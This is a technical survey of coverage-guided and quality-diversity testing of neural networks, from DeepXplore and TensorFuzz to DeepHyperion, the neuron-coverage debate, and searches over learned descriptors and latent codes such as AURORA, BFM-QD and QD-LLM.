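Activation patterns depend on what an image shows, at least in small networks. Pei and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 268 neurons and found that an image activated about 84 of them on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. Inputs that activate new neurons are therefore more likely to differ in content, although this experiment does not show what any of the neurons respond to.

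### DeepXplore

A tester who finds an input that activates a new neuron still has to find out whether the network's answer is wrong. DeepXplore compares the answers of several networks that do the same task, so a person does not have to check each answer. If the networks put an image in different classes, at least one of them has probably made a mistake.

The search starts from an ordinary input that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network, F_j, at random. At each step it also picks a neuron n that no test has activated so far, and changes the input x slightly to increase

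Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n. The sum keeps the other networks' confidence in the original class high, the λ₁ term lowers the chosen network's confidence in that class, and the λ₂ term activates the new neuron. When the networks disagree, DeepXplore stores the input, updates its record of activated neurons and moves to another starting input.

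Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to keep the results realistic. In most of the image experiments, the search could only make the whole picture brighter or darker. One self-driving network correctly steered left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the scene was slightly darker. DeepXplore produced at least 1,969 disagreements from 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each of the three networks it tested.

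These numbers don't isolate the effect of the coverage term, because the search also rewards disagreement directly. Pei and colleagues therefore ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST images with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0), and repeated the comparison three times.

| Run | Coverage term | Average distance from starting image | Neuron coverage | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
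| 1 | off | 237.9 | 69.4% | 871 |
| 1 | on | 283.3 | 70.6% | 776 |
| 2 | off | 194.6 | 66.7% | 789 |
| 2 | on | 253.2 | 67.8% | 680 |
| 3 | off | 170.8 | 68.9% | 734 |
| 3 | on | 182.7 | 70.2% | 658 |

The distance in the third column, which Pei and colleagues call diversity, is the sum of the pixel differences between each generated image and its own starting image. It does not compare the generated images with one another. Since the search could only brighten or darken the images, a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness. The coverage term increased this distance and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues argue that the number fell because the search spent less effort on repeated versions of the same mistake, but the table does not establish that the remaining mistakes were more varied.

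DeepXplore has two of the main parts of a quality-diversity search. It measures difference by the new neurons an image activates, and quality by disagreement between the tested networks. It lacks an archive in which similar solutions compete. It records which neurons have been active but does not store an image for each one, so a better image cannot replace a worse one.

A neuron that stays inactive, like an empty cell in an archive, may be impossible to reach, or the search may have failed to reach it. Pei and colleagues report reaching full coverage of each MNIST network in less than eight seconds, but they left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

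### TensorFuzz

Fuzzing is a way to test software by feeding it large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input if it runs new code, and later alters it again. TensorFuzz does the same for neural networks, but keeps an input if it produces a new kind of activation vector. The stored inputs form the corpus, which starts with one or more ordinary inputs. The program then repeats these steps:

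1. Choose an input from the corpus, with a preference for recent additions.
2. Alter it, by adding random noise to an image or by inserting, deleting or replacing a character in a text.
3. Run the network and record the chosen activations, along with any numbers needed to check for a fault.
4. Find the nearest activation vector already in the corpus. If it is more than a distance L away, add the new input to the corpus.
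5. If the input causes the fault the tester is looking for, add it to a separate list of failures.

The distance L is necessary because almost every input produces a vector at least slightly different from all earlier ones. If any difference counted, the corpus would fill with near-copies.

Step 4 resembles novelty search with k = 1, except that novelty search also uses the distance to choose parents, so it favors a candidate far from all the others over one that barely passes the threshold. TensorFuzz treats the two alike once they are in the corpus.

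TensorFuzz also has no fitness measure for choosing between similar inputs. Suppose it had stored the first three candidates from the two-unit example, with L = 0.2. It would keep (0.8, 0.6), whose nearest neighbour is 0.32 away, and discard (1, 0.1), whose nearest neighbour is 0.14 away. MAP-Elites kept (1, 0.1) for its higher output. If a higher output meant being closer to a fault, TensorFuzz would have discarded an input that could help find one.

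The tester chooses which activations to compare. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the logits (the output layer's values before softmax) or from the layer just before them, so some of TensorFuzz's success may have little to do with layers further from the output.

#### Faults found

Odena and Goodfellow tested TensorFuzz on three kinds of fault. They first trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could return "not a number", a computer's result for an undefined operation. No MNIST image triggered the error. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an image that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

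They then compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy quantised, or compressed, to 16-bit numbers to save memory. The two versions gave the same answer for all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz found altered versions of 70 per cent of its starting images on which the two classifiers disagreed, while random search found none after trying the same number of alterations. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is a lot if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST. Odena and Goodfellow still considered nearly all such images unambiguous.

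The last TensorFuzz test used a small language model that wrote Shakespearean text one character at a time. Two prompts counted as different if the hidden states they produced were far enough apart. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz found prompts that made the model write six of ten forbidden words, while random search found prompts for one. Both methods found prompts that made the model repeat itself. Each method ran only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

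TensorFuzz can alter an image repeatedly, because it can start from any image it has added to the corpus. Odena and Goodfellow do not explain whether the random search they compared it with could also build on its own results. If random search always started from the original images, TensorFuzz may have won partly by accumulating changes. A useful control would keep the same number of altered images but choose them at random instead of by their activations.

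### DeepEvolution and the coverage plateau

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, used neuron coverage directly as the fitness. Their search varies the settings of ordinary image changes such as brightness, blur, rotation and scaling. They set limits by hand to preserve the meaning of each image and rejected results that looked too different from the original. The fitness of a candidate is

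fitness = 0.1 × (neurons active for the altered image but not for its original) + 1.0 × (neurons that no earlier test has activated)

They tried seven swarm algorithms, which move a population of candidates through the space of settings, usually guided by the best ones found so far. Each population had ten candidates and ran for ten rounds.

A sample of 50 MNIST images activated 44.8 per cent of the neurons in a digit classifier. The altered images quickly raised this coverage to between 86.6 and 94.9 per cent, depending on the algorithm. The search then found hardly any new neurons, so the larger part of the fitness stopped providing guidance and only the comparison with the original image remained useful.

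Neuron coverage reaches its maximum once every neuron has been active in some image, even if most combinations of active neurons have never occurred. A plateau at 95 per cent therefore does not mean that the search covered 95 per cent of the network's possible behaviour.

Starting with 100 MNIST images instead of 50 raised the final coverage by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points but roughly doubled the number of errors found. The algorithms differed far more in errors found than in coverage. With 50 images, the bat algorithm had the highest coverage, 94.85 per cent, and found 488 errors, while the whale optimisation algorithm reached 94.55 per cent and found 1,702.

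DeepEvolution found more differences than TensorFuzz between a digit classifier and its 16-bit copy. Starting from 50 images, TensorFuzz found 8, while DeepEvolution's seven algorithms found between 24 and 71. Ben Braiek and Khomh gave both methods the same number of test cases, but DeepEvolution could rotate and rescale images, while TensorFuzz normally adds noise to them. DeepEvolution's better result could therefore come as much from the types of change as from the population search.

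### Searches that describe the input instead

A tester can also ignore hidden activations and measure how the inputs themselves differ. Two tools from a related group of researchers do this with algorithms much closer to a full quality-diversity search. Both represent a handwritten digit as a set of curves and a road as a line through several control points. The search moves the points that define these shapes, so its digits still look like pen strokes and its roads work in a driving simulator.

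#### DeepJanus

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs of which the network handles one correctly and the other incorrectly. Such a pair lies on the boundary of what the network can do. DeepJanus combines novelty search with an algorithm that optimises two goals at once. One goal is to get close to the boundary. The other is to maximise

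f₁(x) = (distance from pair x to the nearest pair in the archive) − k × (distance between the two members of x)

DeepJanus adds a boundary pair to its archive if the pair is far enough from its nearest neighbour. If it is too close, DeepJanus keeps whichever of the two pairs has members that are more alike. TensorFuzz lacks this local competition. The distance compares pixels for digits and shapes for roads. These distances are easier to relate to the input than distances between activation vectors, but a tester cannot learn from them which property of a digit caused the mistake.

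The boundary gave useful information about a network's quality. Riccio and Tonella compared a digit classifier that was 99.11 per cent accurate with a poorly trained one that was 84.34 per cent accurate. They showed people 90 misclassified images from the boundary of each. People recognised the digits in 69 of the images from the better network and 82 of those from the worse one, so more of the worse network's mistakes were on digits that people could still read.

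The contrast was larger for self-driving networks. Only 1 of the 142 boundary roads for the better network had curves gentle enough to meet American highway guidelines, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse network. Failures on roads that meet the guidelines matter more because engineers might build such roads.

#### DeepHyperion

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites with properties that people can name. To choose these properties for digits, three team members labelled 630 MNIST images and looked for formulas that matched their judgements. They measured boldness by the number of light pixels, discontinuity by the gaps between strokes, and rotation by the slope of the digit. They dropped smoothness because people often disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings.

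Each map has two of these properties as its axes. The search minimizes a fitness value, which is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. A negative value means the network has misclassified the image. Each cell therefore keeps the image that comes closest to being misclassified, or is misclassified by the widest margin, for its combination of properties, such as thin and strongly tilted.

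In one-hour runs on MNIST, DeepHyperion found an average of 1,163 to 7,292 errors, depending on the pair of properties. DeepJanus found 43, and DLFuzz, which alters pixels to mislead a network and raise neuron coverage, found 111. These totals partly reflect how many similar inputs each tool keeps, since DeepJanus rejects most near-duplicates. The number of map cells with at least one error is more informative. DeepHyperion found errors in more than 100 cells for every pair of properties, and for boldness and rotation it found them in over 250 more cells than the next best tool.

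For a self-driving car, the best map measured how much the steering angle varied and how far the car was from the centre of its lane. Both describe the car's behaviour rather than the road. On this map, DeepHyperion filled an average of 53.4 cells with failures, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus.

DeepHyperion had an advantage in these comparisons because the maps used the same properties that guided its search. It might do worse on a map of hidden activations. The results show that MAP-Elites can find failures across a range of chosen properties, but not that those properties are generally better than activations.

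The table compares how the five tools work.

| Tool | What counts as different | What counts as good | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | a newly activated neuron | disagreement between networks | every disagreement |
| TensorFuzz | distance between activation vectors | nothing during selection | sufficiently different inputs, plus a list of failures |
| DeepEvolution | newly activated neurons | the same count of neurons | every failure |
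| DeepJanus | distance between pixels or road shapes | closeness to the boundary | boundary pairs, with competition between neighbours |
| DeepHyperion | named properties of the input or the car's behaviour | closeness to a mistake | the best input in each cell |

The practical advantage of hidden activations is that nobody has to decide which properties matter. TensorFuzz can work with images or text and needs no model of how to draw a digit. It may also separate two images that look alike but lead to different calculations in the network. DeepHyperion needs people to label examples and find suitable measurements, which becomes harder as the inputs get more complex. But a developer can see from DeepHyperion's map, and not from a list of activated neurons, that a network has trouble with thin, broken fives, and can then collect more of them for training.

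### The dispute over coverage and faults

Neuron coverage is only useful for testing if higher coverage leads to better tests. *DeepXplore* and *DeepEvolution* both found many errors while increasing coverage, but they also searched for inputs likely to change a network's answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes to this search for adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) rather than to high coverage. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, while natural examples were sparse.

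Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and errors more thoroughly. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that spreads activation more evenly across a layer. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets with different coverage, for eight networks that classified images or steered cars. They calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network.

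Only 2 of 64 combinations of network, method and threshold had a strong positive correlation (at least 0.7), and 33 had a negative correlation. The results varied a lot between networks. One CIFAR-10 network had several moderate positive correlations, between 0.5 and 0.6, but the averages across networks were mostly close to zero. This is good evidence that coverage does not reliably predict errors, but weaker evidence that raising coverage usually does harm.

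The average share of successful attacks also fell, from 65 per cent without the extra term to 35 per cent at the term's highest weight. Part of that drop is expected, because a search that puts more weight on one goal has less freedom to pursue another. The drop still shows that a tester who tries to increase coverage may find fewer errors, as happened on a smaller scale with DeepXplore.

The team also checked whether the images looked natural and whether the network's answers remained spread across the classes. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with natural-looking images in 1 of 64 results and with balanced answers in 3 of 64. An experiment with digits helps explain the imbalance. Images of the digit 8 tended to activate more neurons than other digits, so altering images to raise coverage pushed them towards 8. The test set began with 30 images of each digit, but by the end 45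 per cent of the network's answers were 8.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage with the quality of the network itself. They also compared coverage-guided tests with methods that follow gradients. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, describe that work as casting doubt on the usefulness of the existing coverage measures.

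#### Attempts to improve the measure

One criticism of plain neuron coverage is that it treats every neuron as equally important. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, estimate which parts of each layer matter most and use them to judge how varied a test set is. They report that this helped in experiments on several datasets and networks.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which does away with thresholds and takes account of how neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons, it is the average absolute value in the layer's covariance matrix:

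NLC_l = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

Here cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) measures how the activations of neurons i and j vary together over the test set. When i = j, it is the variance of neuron i. The network's score is the sum of its layers' values. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than earlier measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The score is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests count, but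 100 if 10 and −10 come first, because the other two are ignored.

The effect also occurs in larger networks, where shuffling the same ImageNet images changed the score by as much as 10.4 per cent. The score was supposed to reflect all the layers, but the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. They suggest reporting each layer separately. The number of filled cells in a MAP-Elites archive does not have the ordering problem, because a new solution cannot empty a cell.

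Kim and colleagues also question how researchers decide that one test set is better than another. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that 10,000 different images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. In a CIFAR-10 network, however, copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced nearly the same distribution of activations as the full test set. The distribution for copies of 100 images from a single cluster differed from that of the full test set almost 200 times as much. Repeated images can therefore score as varied on a measure based on activations if the originals are well chosen, and averaging over the whole set hides how few originals there were.

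They also object more generally that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only difficult cases can expose many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. This answers part of the criticism of neuron coverage, since a measure that correlates weakly with successful attacks may still be useful for checking ordinary behaviour. But supporters of a coverage measure then need other evidence of its value.

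Kim and colleagues recommend testing coverage measures against a wider range of faults, including faults introduced on purpose. In a small example, they made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered images that had not changed the original network's answers exposed 46. This contradicts the assumption that the altered images must be worse at exposing faults, though the difference is too small to show that they are better.

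They also suggest building each measure into a test generator and comparing the faults it finds. The fairest such comparison between activations and readable properties would use the same images, alterations and computing time, and change only the descriptor. The comparisons between TensorFuzz, DeepEvolution, DeepJanus and DeepHyperion changed several of these at once.

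## Hidden layers as learned descriptors and as spaces to search

Software testers record hidden activations to find mistakes in the network that computes them. Other researchers use a network's internals to search for other things, such as robot movements or varied pictures of a face. Some take their descriptor from a hidden layer, while others search the vectors that a trained model turns into behaviour, pictures or text. Most of these searches have all the parts of a quality-diversity algorithm.

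### AURORA

A hand-made descriptor limits what a search can find. If an engineer describes a robot's run by where the robot stops, the search does not reward finding different routes to the same place. AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, learns a descriptor from the robot's sensor data instead.

AURORA learns its descriptor with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. This layer has too few units to copy the input number by number, so its activations have to summarise the input, and AURORA uses them as the descriptor. The layers that compute these activations form the encoder, and the layers that rebuild the input from them form the decoder.

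Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, tested AURORA on a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged robot, and an arm that pushes a puck. For the first two, the sensor data were a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, showing the scene from above at the end of the run. The encoder usually reduced its 12,288 numbers to ten. For the arm, the data were 50 successive positions of the puck. The search repeats these steps:

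1. Copy controllers from the archive, change them at random and run them.
2. Pass the sensor data from each run through the encoder to get a descriptor.
3. Add a controller to the archive if it is different enough from those already there, or fit enough to replace a similar one.
4. After iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, train the autoencoder further on the data from all the controllers in the archive.
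5. Recompute every descriptor with the new encoder and place the controllers in the archive again.

The last step is necessary because retraining changes a controller's descriptor even though its behaviour stays the same. Suppose descriptors must be at least 0.3 apart, and two controllers have descriptors of 0.2 and 0.7. If the new encoder gives them 0.6 and 0.8, only one can stay in the archive. The other does not come back, even if a later encoder separates the two again.

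Retraining can also stretch or shrink the whole descriptor space, so a fixed minimum distance would not work for long. Grillotti and Cully adjust the distance d at every iteration:

d ← d × [1 + K × (N − N_target)]

Here N is the number of controllers in the archive, N_target is the number the researcher wants, and K is a small constant. When the archive is too large, d grows and new controllers become harder to admit. For example, if K = 0.00001 and the archive holds 10,500 controllers with a target of 10,000, d grows by half a per cent.

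#### Comparison with hand-made descriptors

The main baseline was the same algorithm with a hand-made descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck. Over 20 runs per task, AURORA covered nearly as much of a 40 by 40 grid of final positions as this baseline did. Grillotti and Cully chose tasks in which the sensor data always contained the final position, so the result shows that the encoder preserved this information, but not that an encoder would find the right property in data where it is harder to see.

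AURORA also found variety that the baseline did not select for. Some runs with the six-legged robot produced controllers that rolled it onto its back, and encoders with more than two dimensions led to a wider range of final orientations than the hand-made descriptor did. In the puck task, AURORA found more varied routes to the same place, but the best controller in each cell of the position grid had lower fitness than the baseline's. This may be because an archive of limited size that has to hold many routes to each place has less room to improve any one of them.

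#### Bias in the encoder

An autoencoder learns the features that best help it reproduce its input, which may not be the ones a researcher cares about. For example, most pixels in an image of a maze show walls and floor that never change. The training data are also biased because they come from the search itself. If early controllers all stop near the start, the encoder learns to distinguish positions there.

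Grillotti and Cully found that this history can have a lasting effect on the encoder. In the maze, a two-dimensional encoder sometimes gave very different descriptors to robots that had stopped close together. When they trained a new encoder from scratch on the same final archive, the map became more coherent. The images had contained the necessary information, but the original encoder had arranged it badly because it learned while the search was slowly spreading through the maze.

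The search can make matters worse by favouring solutions that the encoder represents poorly. One version of AURORA chose parents whose sensor data the autoencoder reproduced least accurately, assuming that such data must be new. This helped at first, but coverage for the six-legged robot dropped after 5,000 iterations. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive had filled with outliers that spoiled the encoder's training.

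### Voronoi cells and VQ-Elites

AURORA uses a minimum distance instead of cells. The alternative, CVT-MAP-Elites, has a fixed number of cells, which Vassiliades and colleagues build before the search starts. They scatter the chosen number of centres and a much larger number of sample points at random. They then assign each sample point to its nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its points, and repeat. The centres end up well spread, and each cell, called a Voronoi cell, contains everything closer to its centre than to any other centre.

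This procedure spreads the cells over all possible descriptor values, including those that no solution can produce. As Grillotti and Cully point out, the pictures a camera might take of a robot are a tiny subset of all possible combinations of pixels. If cells were spread evenly over all those combinations, nearly all would stay empty and the real pictures would fall into a few. The same would happen with hidden activations if ordinary inputs reach only a small part of the activation space.

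Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, let the cells follow the data. Their algorithm, VQ-Elites, uses a type of autoencoder that keeps a list of vectors called a codebook. The encoder turns an input x into a vector z(x), and the network then replaces that vector with the nearest codebook entry:

q(x) = the entry cᵢ for which ‖z(x) − cᵢ‖² is smallest

The decoder must rebuild the input from this entry alone, so training moves the entries to where they represent the data well. VQ-Elites uses the entries as the centres of its archive cells. Every five iterations, it retrains the network, then moves the cells and reassigns every elite.

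The codebook entries tend to move more slowly than the encoder's outputs, which can leave new behaviours far from any cell centre. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis therefore restrict each number in the encoder's output to between −1 and 1. They also spread the initial entries evenly over this range, much as CVT-MAP-Elites does.

They tested VQ-Elites on a wheeled robot, using an image of its final position as the sensor data. In an open room, VQ-Elites covered nearly every position, but MAP-Elites with a hand-made grid had a higher QD-score. In an L-shaped room, where many cells of a simple rectangular grid lie outside the walls, VQ-Elites had the best QD-score and far higher coverage than MAP-Elites. An engineer who knew the shape of the room could have drawn a better grid, so this result supports learned cells when the researcher does not know what is possible.

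Standard AURORA did worst in the open room, which conflicts with Grillotti and Cully's good results on a similar task. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis used the published settings and contacted the researchers, but could not reproduce those results exactly. AURORA did much better when they restricted its descriptor space in the same way and let newer solutions replace older ones regardless of fitness during early iterations. Learned descriptors therefore seem sensitive to training details that fixed descriptors avoid.

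The encoder in VQ-Elites also became biased, because early solutions were too similar and little of each image showed anything useful. The researchers fixed this by removing near-identical images from the training set, which they identified by how much the robot's outline overlapped between images. Measuring overlap works for position, but it would discard images whose differences take up few pixels.

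Both studies measured success on a hand-made set of cells, because each retraining changes what coverage of the learned cells means. To get such a measure for a robot arm, Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis had to calculate a million possible poses and group them into clusters. A learned descriptor can guide a search without much knowledge of the task, but evaluating the results still required that knowledge.

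These experiments use the encoder as a measuring instrument and do not study the encoder itself. Its weights change during the search, so two activation vectors are comparable only if the same version of the encoder produced them. Using a hidden layer of a frozen model as the descriptor would avoid repeatedly re-placing solutions in the archive, but would limit the search to the distinctions already encoded in that layer.

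### Following gradients through an image generator

The rest of these experiments search the latent codes of trained models, as XDream does, but they keep codes for many kinds of output instead of looking for the one image that most strongly activates a neuron.

Ordinary MAP-Elites changes a code at random and waits to see where the result lands. If the fitness and descriptor both come from neural networks, a program can instead calculate how they would respond to a small change in each number of the code. These responses form a gradient. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, use gradients to create a new code θ′ from an old one θ:

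θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + cₖ∇mₖ(θ)

∇f is the gradient of the fitness, and ∇m₁ to ∇mₖ are the gradients of the k descriptor measurements, all scaled to the same length. In the simplest version, the coefficients c₀ to cₖ are random numbers redrawn at each step. The absolute value keeps the fitness term pointing toward higher fitness, while the other coefficients can be positive or negative.

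For example, take the code (1, 0), with ∇f = (0, 1) and a single descriptor gradient ∇m₁ = (1, 0). With c₀ = −0.2 and c₁ = 0.5, the new code is (1.5, 0.2). With c₁ = −0.5, it is (0.5, 0.2). Both steps should raise the fitness, but they move in opposite directions along the descriptor.

Random coefficients waste many steps, so an improved algorithm, CMA-MEGA, learns which coefficients work. It tries a batch of them from one starting code, ranks the resulting codes by how much they improve the archive, and shifts its next batch towards the coefficients that produced the highest-ranked codes. Codes that fill an empty cell rank above those that replace an elite. With two descriptor measurements, the algorithm has to learn about only three coefficients, however long the code is.

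#### Faces scored by CLIP

The main test on a neural network used StyleGAN, which generated images of faces, and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Fitness was the CLIP score for "Elon Musk with short hair." The two descriptors were the scores for "A person with red hair." and "A man with blue eyes." Each algorithm ran five times for 10,000 iterations.

The QD-scores in the table are totals divided by the number of cells, so dividing them by the coverage gives the approximate average fitness of the filled cells.

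| Algorithm | QD-score | Coverage | Average fitness of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 13.88 | 23.15% | 60.0 |
| MAP-Elites with steps along lines between elites | 16.54 | 25.73% | 64.3 |
| CMA-ME | 18.96 | 26.18% | 72.4 |
| CMA-MEGA | 5.36 | 8.61% | 62.3 |
| CMA-MEGA with Adam | 21.82 | 30.73% | 71.0 |

CMA-ME, the strongest baseline, adapts its random changes to what has worked before but uses no gradients. CMA-MEGA beat it only with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size separately for each number in the code. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suspect that CLIP's scores are much more sensitive to some changes in the code than to others, so a single step size works poorly. With Adam, CMA-MEGA filled more cells than CMA-ME, but the solutions in them were no better on average.

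CLIP supplied both the fitness and the descriptors, so the archive reflects how CLIP scores hair and eyes. An image may be placed in the red-haired part of the archive because of some other feature that CLIP associates with the phrase. Fitness and descriptors can also conflict. For instance, *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) describes a search for "A photo of Jennifer Lopez." that used the match to "A small child." as a descriptor.

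#### Codes outside the usual range

An image generator learns to draw from codes that follow a certain distribution, and its training doesn't prepare it for codes far outside that distribution. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that small changes to the settings of any of the algorithms could send the search too far from the average code, producing unrealistic images with many artefacts. These images could still fill cells if CLIP gave them suitable scores.

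One remedy is to keep every code at a distance of √d from the origin, where d is the number of dimensions. If each number in a code is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length is d, so most codes in a high-dimensional space have a length close to √d. Fixing the distance excludes codes of unusual length but does not guarantee that every direction gives a realistic picture.

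#### A search without cells

The algorithm by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, which improves a group of solutions together instead of filling cells, uses gradients to increase

Σₙ fₙ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢfⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

where fₙ is the fitness of solution n, bₙ is its descriptor, and γ sets how far apart two solutions must be before they stop counting as similar. The first sum rewards fitness, and the second penalises every pair of similar solutions. Two solutions with a fitness of 1 are worth almost 2 if they are far apart, but only 1 if their descriptors are identical. Three identical ones are worth 0, because the formula subtracts a penalty for each of the three pairs. It therefore undervalues tight clusters, and becomes more accurate as the solutions spread out.

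The penalty is small when fitness is low, so poor solutions can improve before they have to move apart. This approach could suit long activation vectors better than cells do. It still needs a distance measure that reflects meaningful differences, and a fitness function and descriptor with usable gradients.

### BFM-QD

A latent code can also determine how a robot behaves. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, by Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, describes BFM-QD, a method that searches the codes of a frozen behaviour model. This model is a network that learned from recordings of simulated robots without any rewards. It takes the robot's current state and a code z of 50 numbers, and outputs the next action.

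Their main model, forward-backward (FB), learns 50 features φ(s) of a robot's state s. A code z roughly describes a task by giving each feature a weight. Given that code, the network should choose actions that bring the robot to states where the weighted total φ(s)ᵀz is high.

BFM-QD runs an ordinary quality-diversity search with these codes as the solutions. It changes a code, scales it back to a length of √50, runs the robot for a full episode, and measures fitness and a descriptor such as the robot's position or how often each foot touches the ground. The archive was a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and each search tested 200,000 codes. Most baselines directly searched the weights of a small controller, about 20,000 numbers instead of 50.

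The table gives average QD-scores over five runs for five of the 18 tasks. "Best baseline" is the highest score among six methods that do not use the behaviour model.

| Task | MAP-Elites on weights | Best baseline | MAP-Elites on codes | CMA-ME on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, run forward | 15,253 | 15,253 | 16,471 | 15,986 |
| HalfCheetah robot, walk backward | 11,874 | 14,326 | 11,246 | 13,617 |
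| Four-legged robot in a maze, save energy | 6 | 509 | 3,406 | 3,657 |
| Arm with a cube, save energy at varied cube heights | 2 | 174 | 4,240 | 5,095 |
| Arm with a cube, pick and place with varied wrist angles | 305 | 680 | 1,783 | 1,953 |

The codes made little difference on the easy walking tasks, and in the second row the best baseline beat both code searches, but they made a very large difference in the maze and with the cube. Random changes to a controller's weights hardly ever make an arm approach a cube, grip it and lift it. The behaviour model can already produce much of that sequence, so the search only has to choose among versions of it.

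#### How much comes from the model

To check how much of this success depended on the search, Bendib and colleagues drew 10,000 codes at random, with no selection or improvement. These codes gave higher coverage and QD-scores than 10,000 random controllers in every environment. Codes for an untrained copy of the model did much worse, so the advantage came from training rather than from having a short code.

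Neither pretraining nor a short code was enough by itself. One baseline trained controllers on the same recordings and then searched their weights. Others compressed controller weights into a latent space, with or without pretraining. The best of these baselines scored 0.15 with the cube on a scale from 0 to 1, while MAP-Elites scored 0.58 when searching the behaviour model's codes.

The model did not need full training either. In two tasks, the QD-score rose sharply over the first 40,000 training steps and levelled off early, while the model's ability to solve a task without search continued to improve. The researchers attribute this to the model acquiring a variety of behaviours before it learns to pick the right one. Quality-diversity search can use that variety because it tests each code in the simulator.

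The results depended heavily on the recordings. In the maze, random exploration gave better results than expert demonstrations, which covered only a few good routes. For the walker, a model trained on recordings from an earlier quality-diversity search scored 5,654, compared with 16,471 for one trained on recordings from a method that seeks out unfamiliar states. The earlier search's recordings were diverse along its two chosen descriptor axes but covered fewer kinds of movement overall, because the search had kept refining solutions close to its elites.

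#### Moving codes towards a task

The FB model also allows a shortcut for improving codes. From the rewards observed so far, BFM-QD can calculate the code z* whose weighted features match them best, using ordinary least squares. It then moves each parent a small part of the way:

z′ = (1 − α)z + αz*

With α = 0.02, this worked as well as a more compute-intensive method that trains an extra network to estimate rewards. With larger steps, above α = 0.1, the codes became too similar and the QD-score fell. Sampling new codes around z* was worse still, scoring 0.16 to 0.18 on the walker compared with 0.92 for the small steps.

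Blending the codes of two elites also helped, especially on the harder tasks, whereas blending the weights of two ordinary controllers had no consistent benefit. Bendib and colleagues conclude that intermediate codes produce intermediate behaviours. The higher QD-score is some indirect evidence that the model arranges behaviours this way in its code space.

### QD-LLM

Before its first layer, a language model converts each input token into a vector called an embedding, normally taken from a fixed table with one entry per token. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolve extra embeddings that need not match any token and place them before the task. Their method, QD-LLM, changes the vectors that enter a frozen model, whereas steering vectors change activations deeper inside.

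Each solution consists of a text and the eight embeddings that helped produce it. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the search space has 32,768 dimensions. Some mutations are random. Others target a neglected part of the archive. For these, the method tests small changes in eight random directions and follows those that move the output toward that part. When the method combines two solutions, it averages their embeddings and asks the language model to merge their texts, so the result does not depend on the embeddings alone.

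The descriptor has a learned part and a hand-designed part. For the learned part, a separate network turns the text into a vector of 768 numbers, which a compression method reduces to two numbers. For programs, the hand-designed part records length, complexity, and whether the code uses loops, recursion, functional programming or library routines. CVT-MAP-Elites divides the combined space into 1,024 cells.

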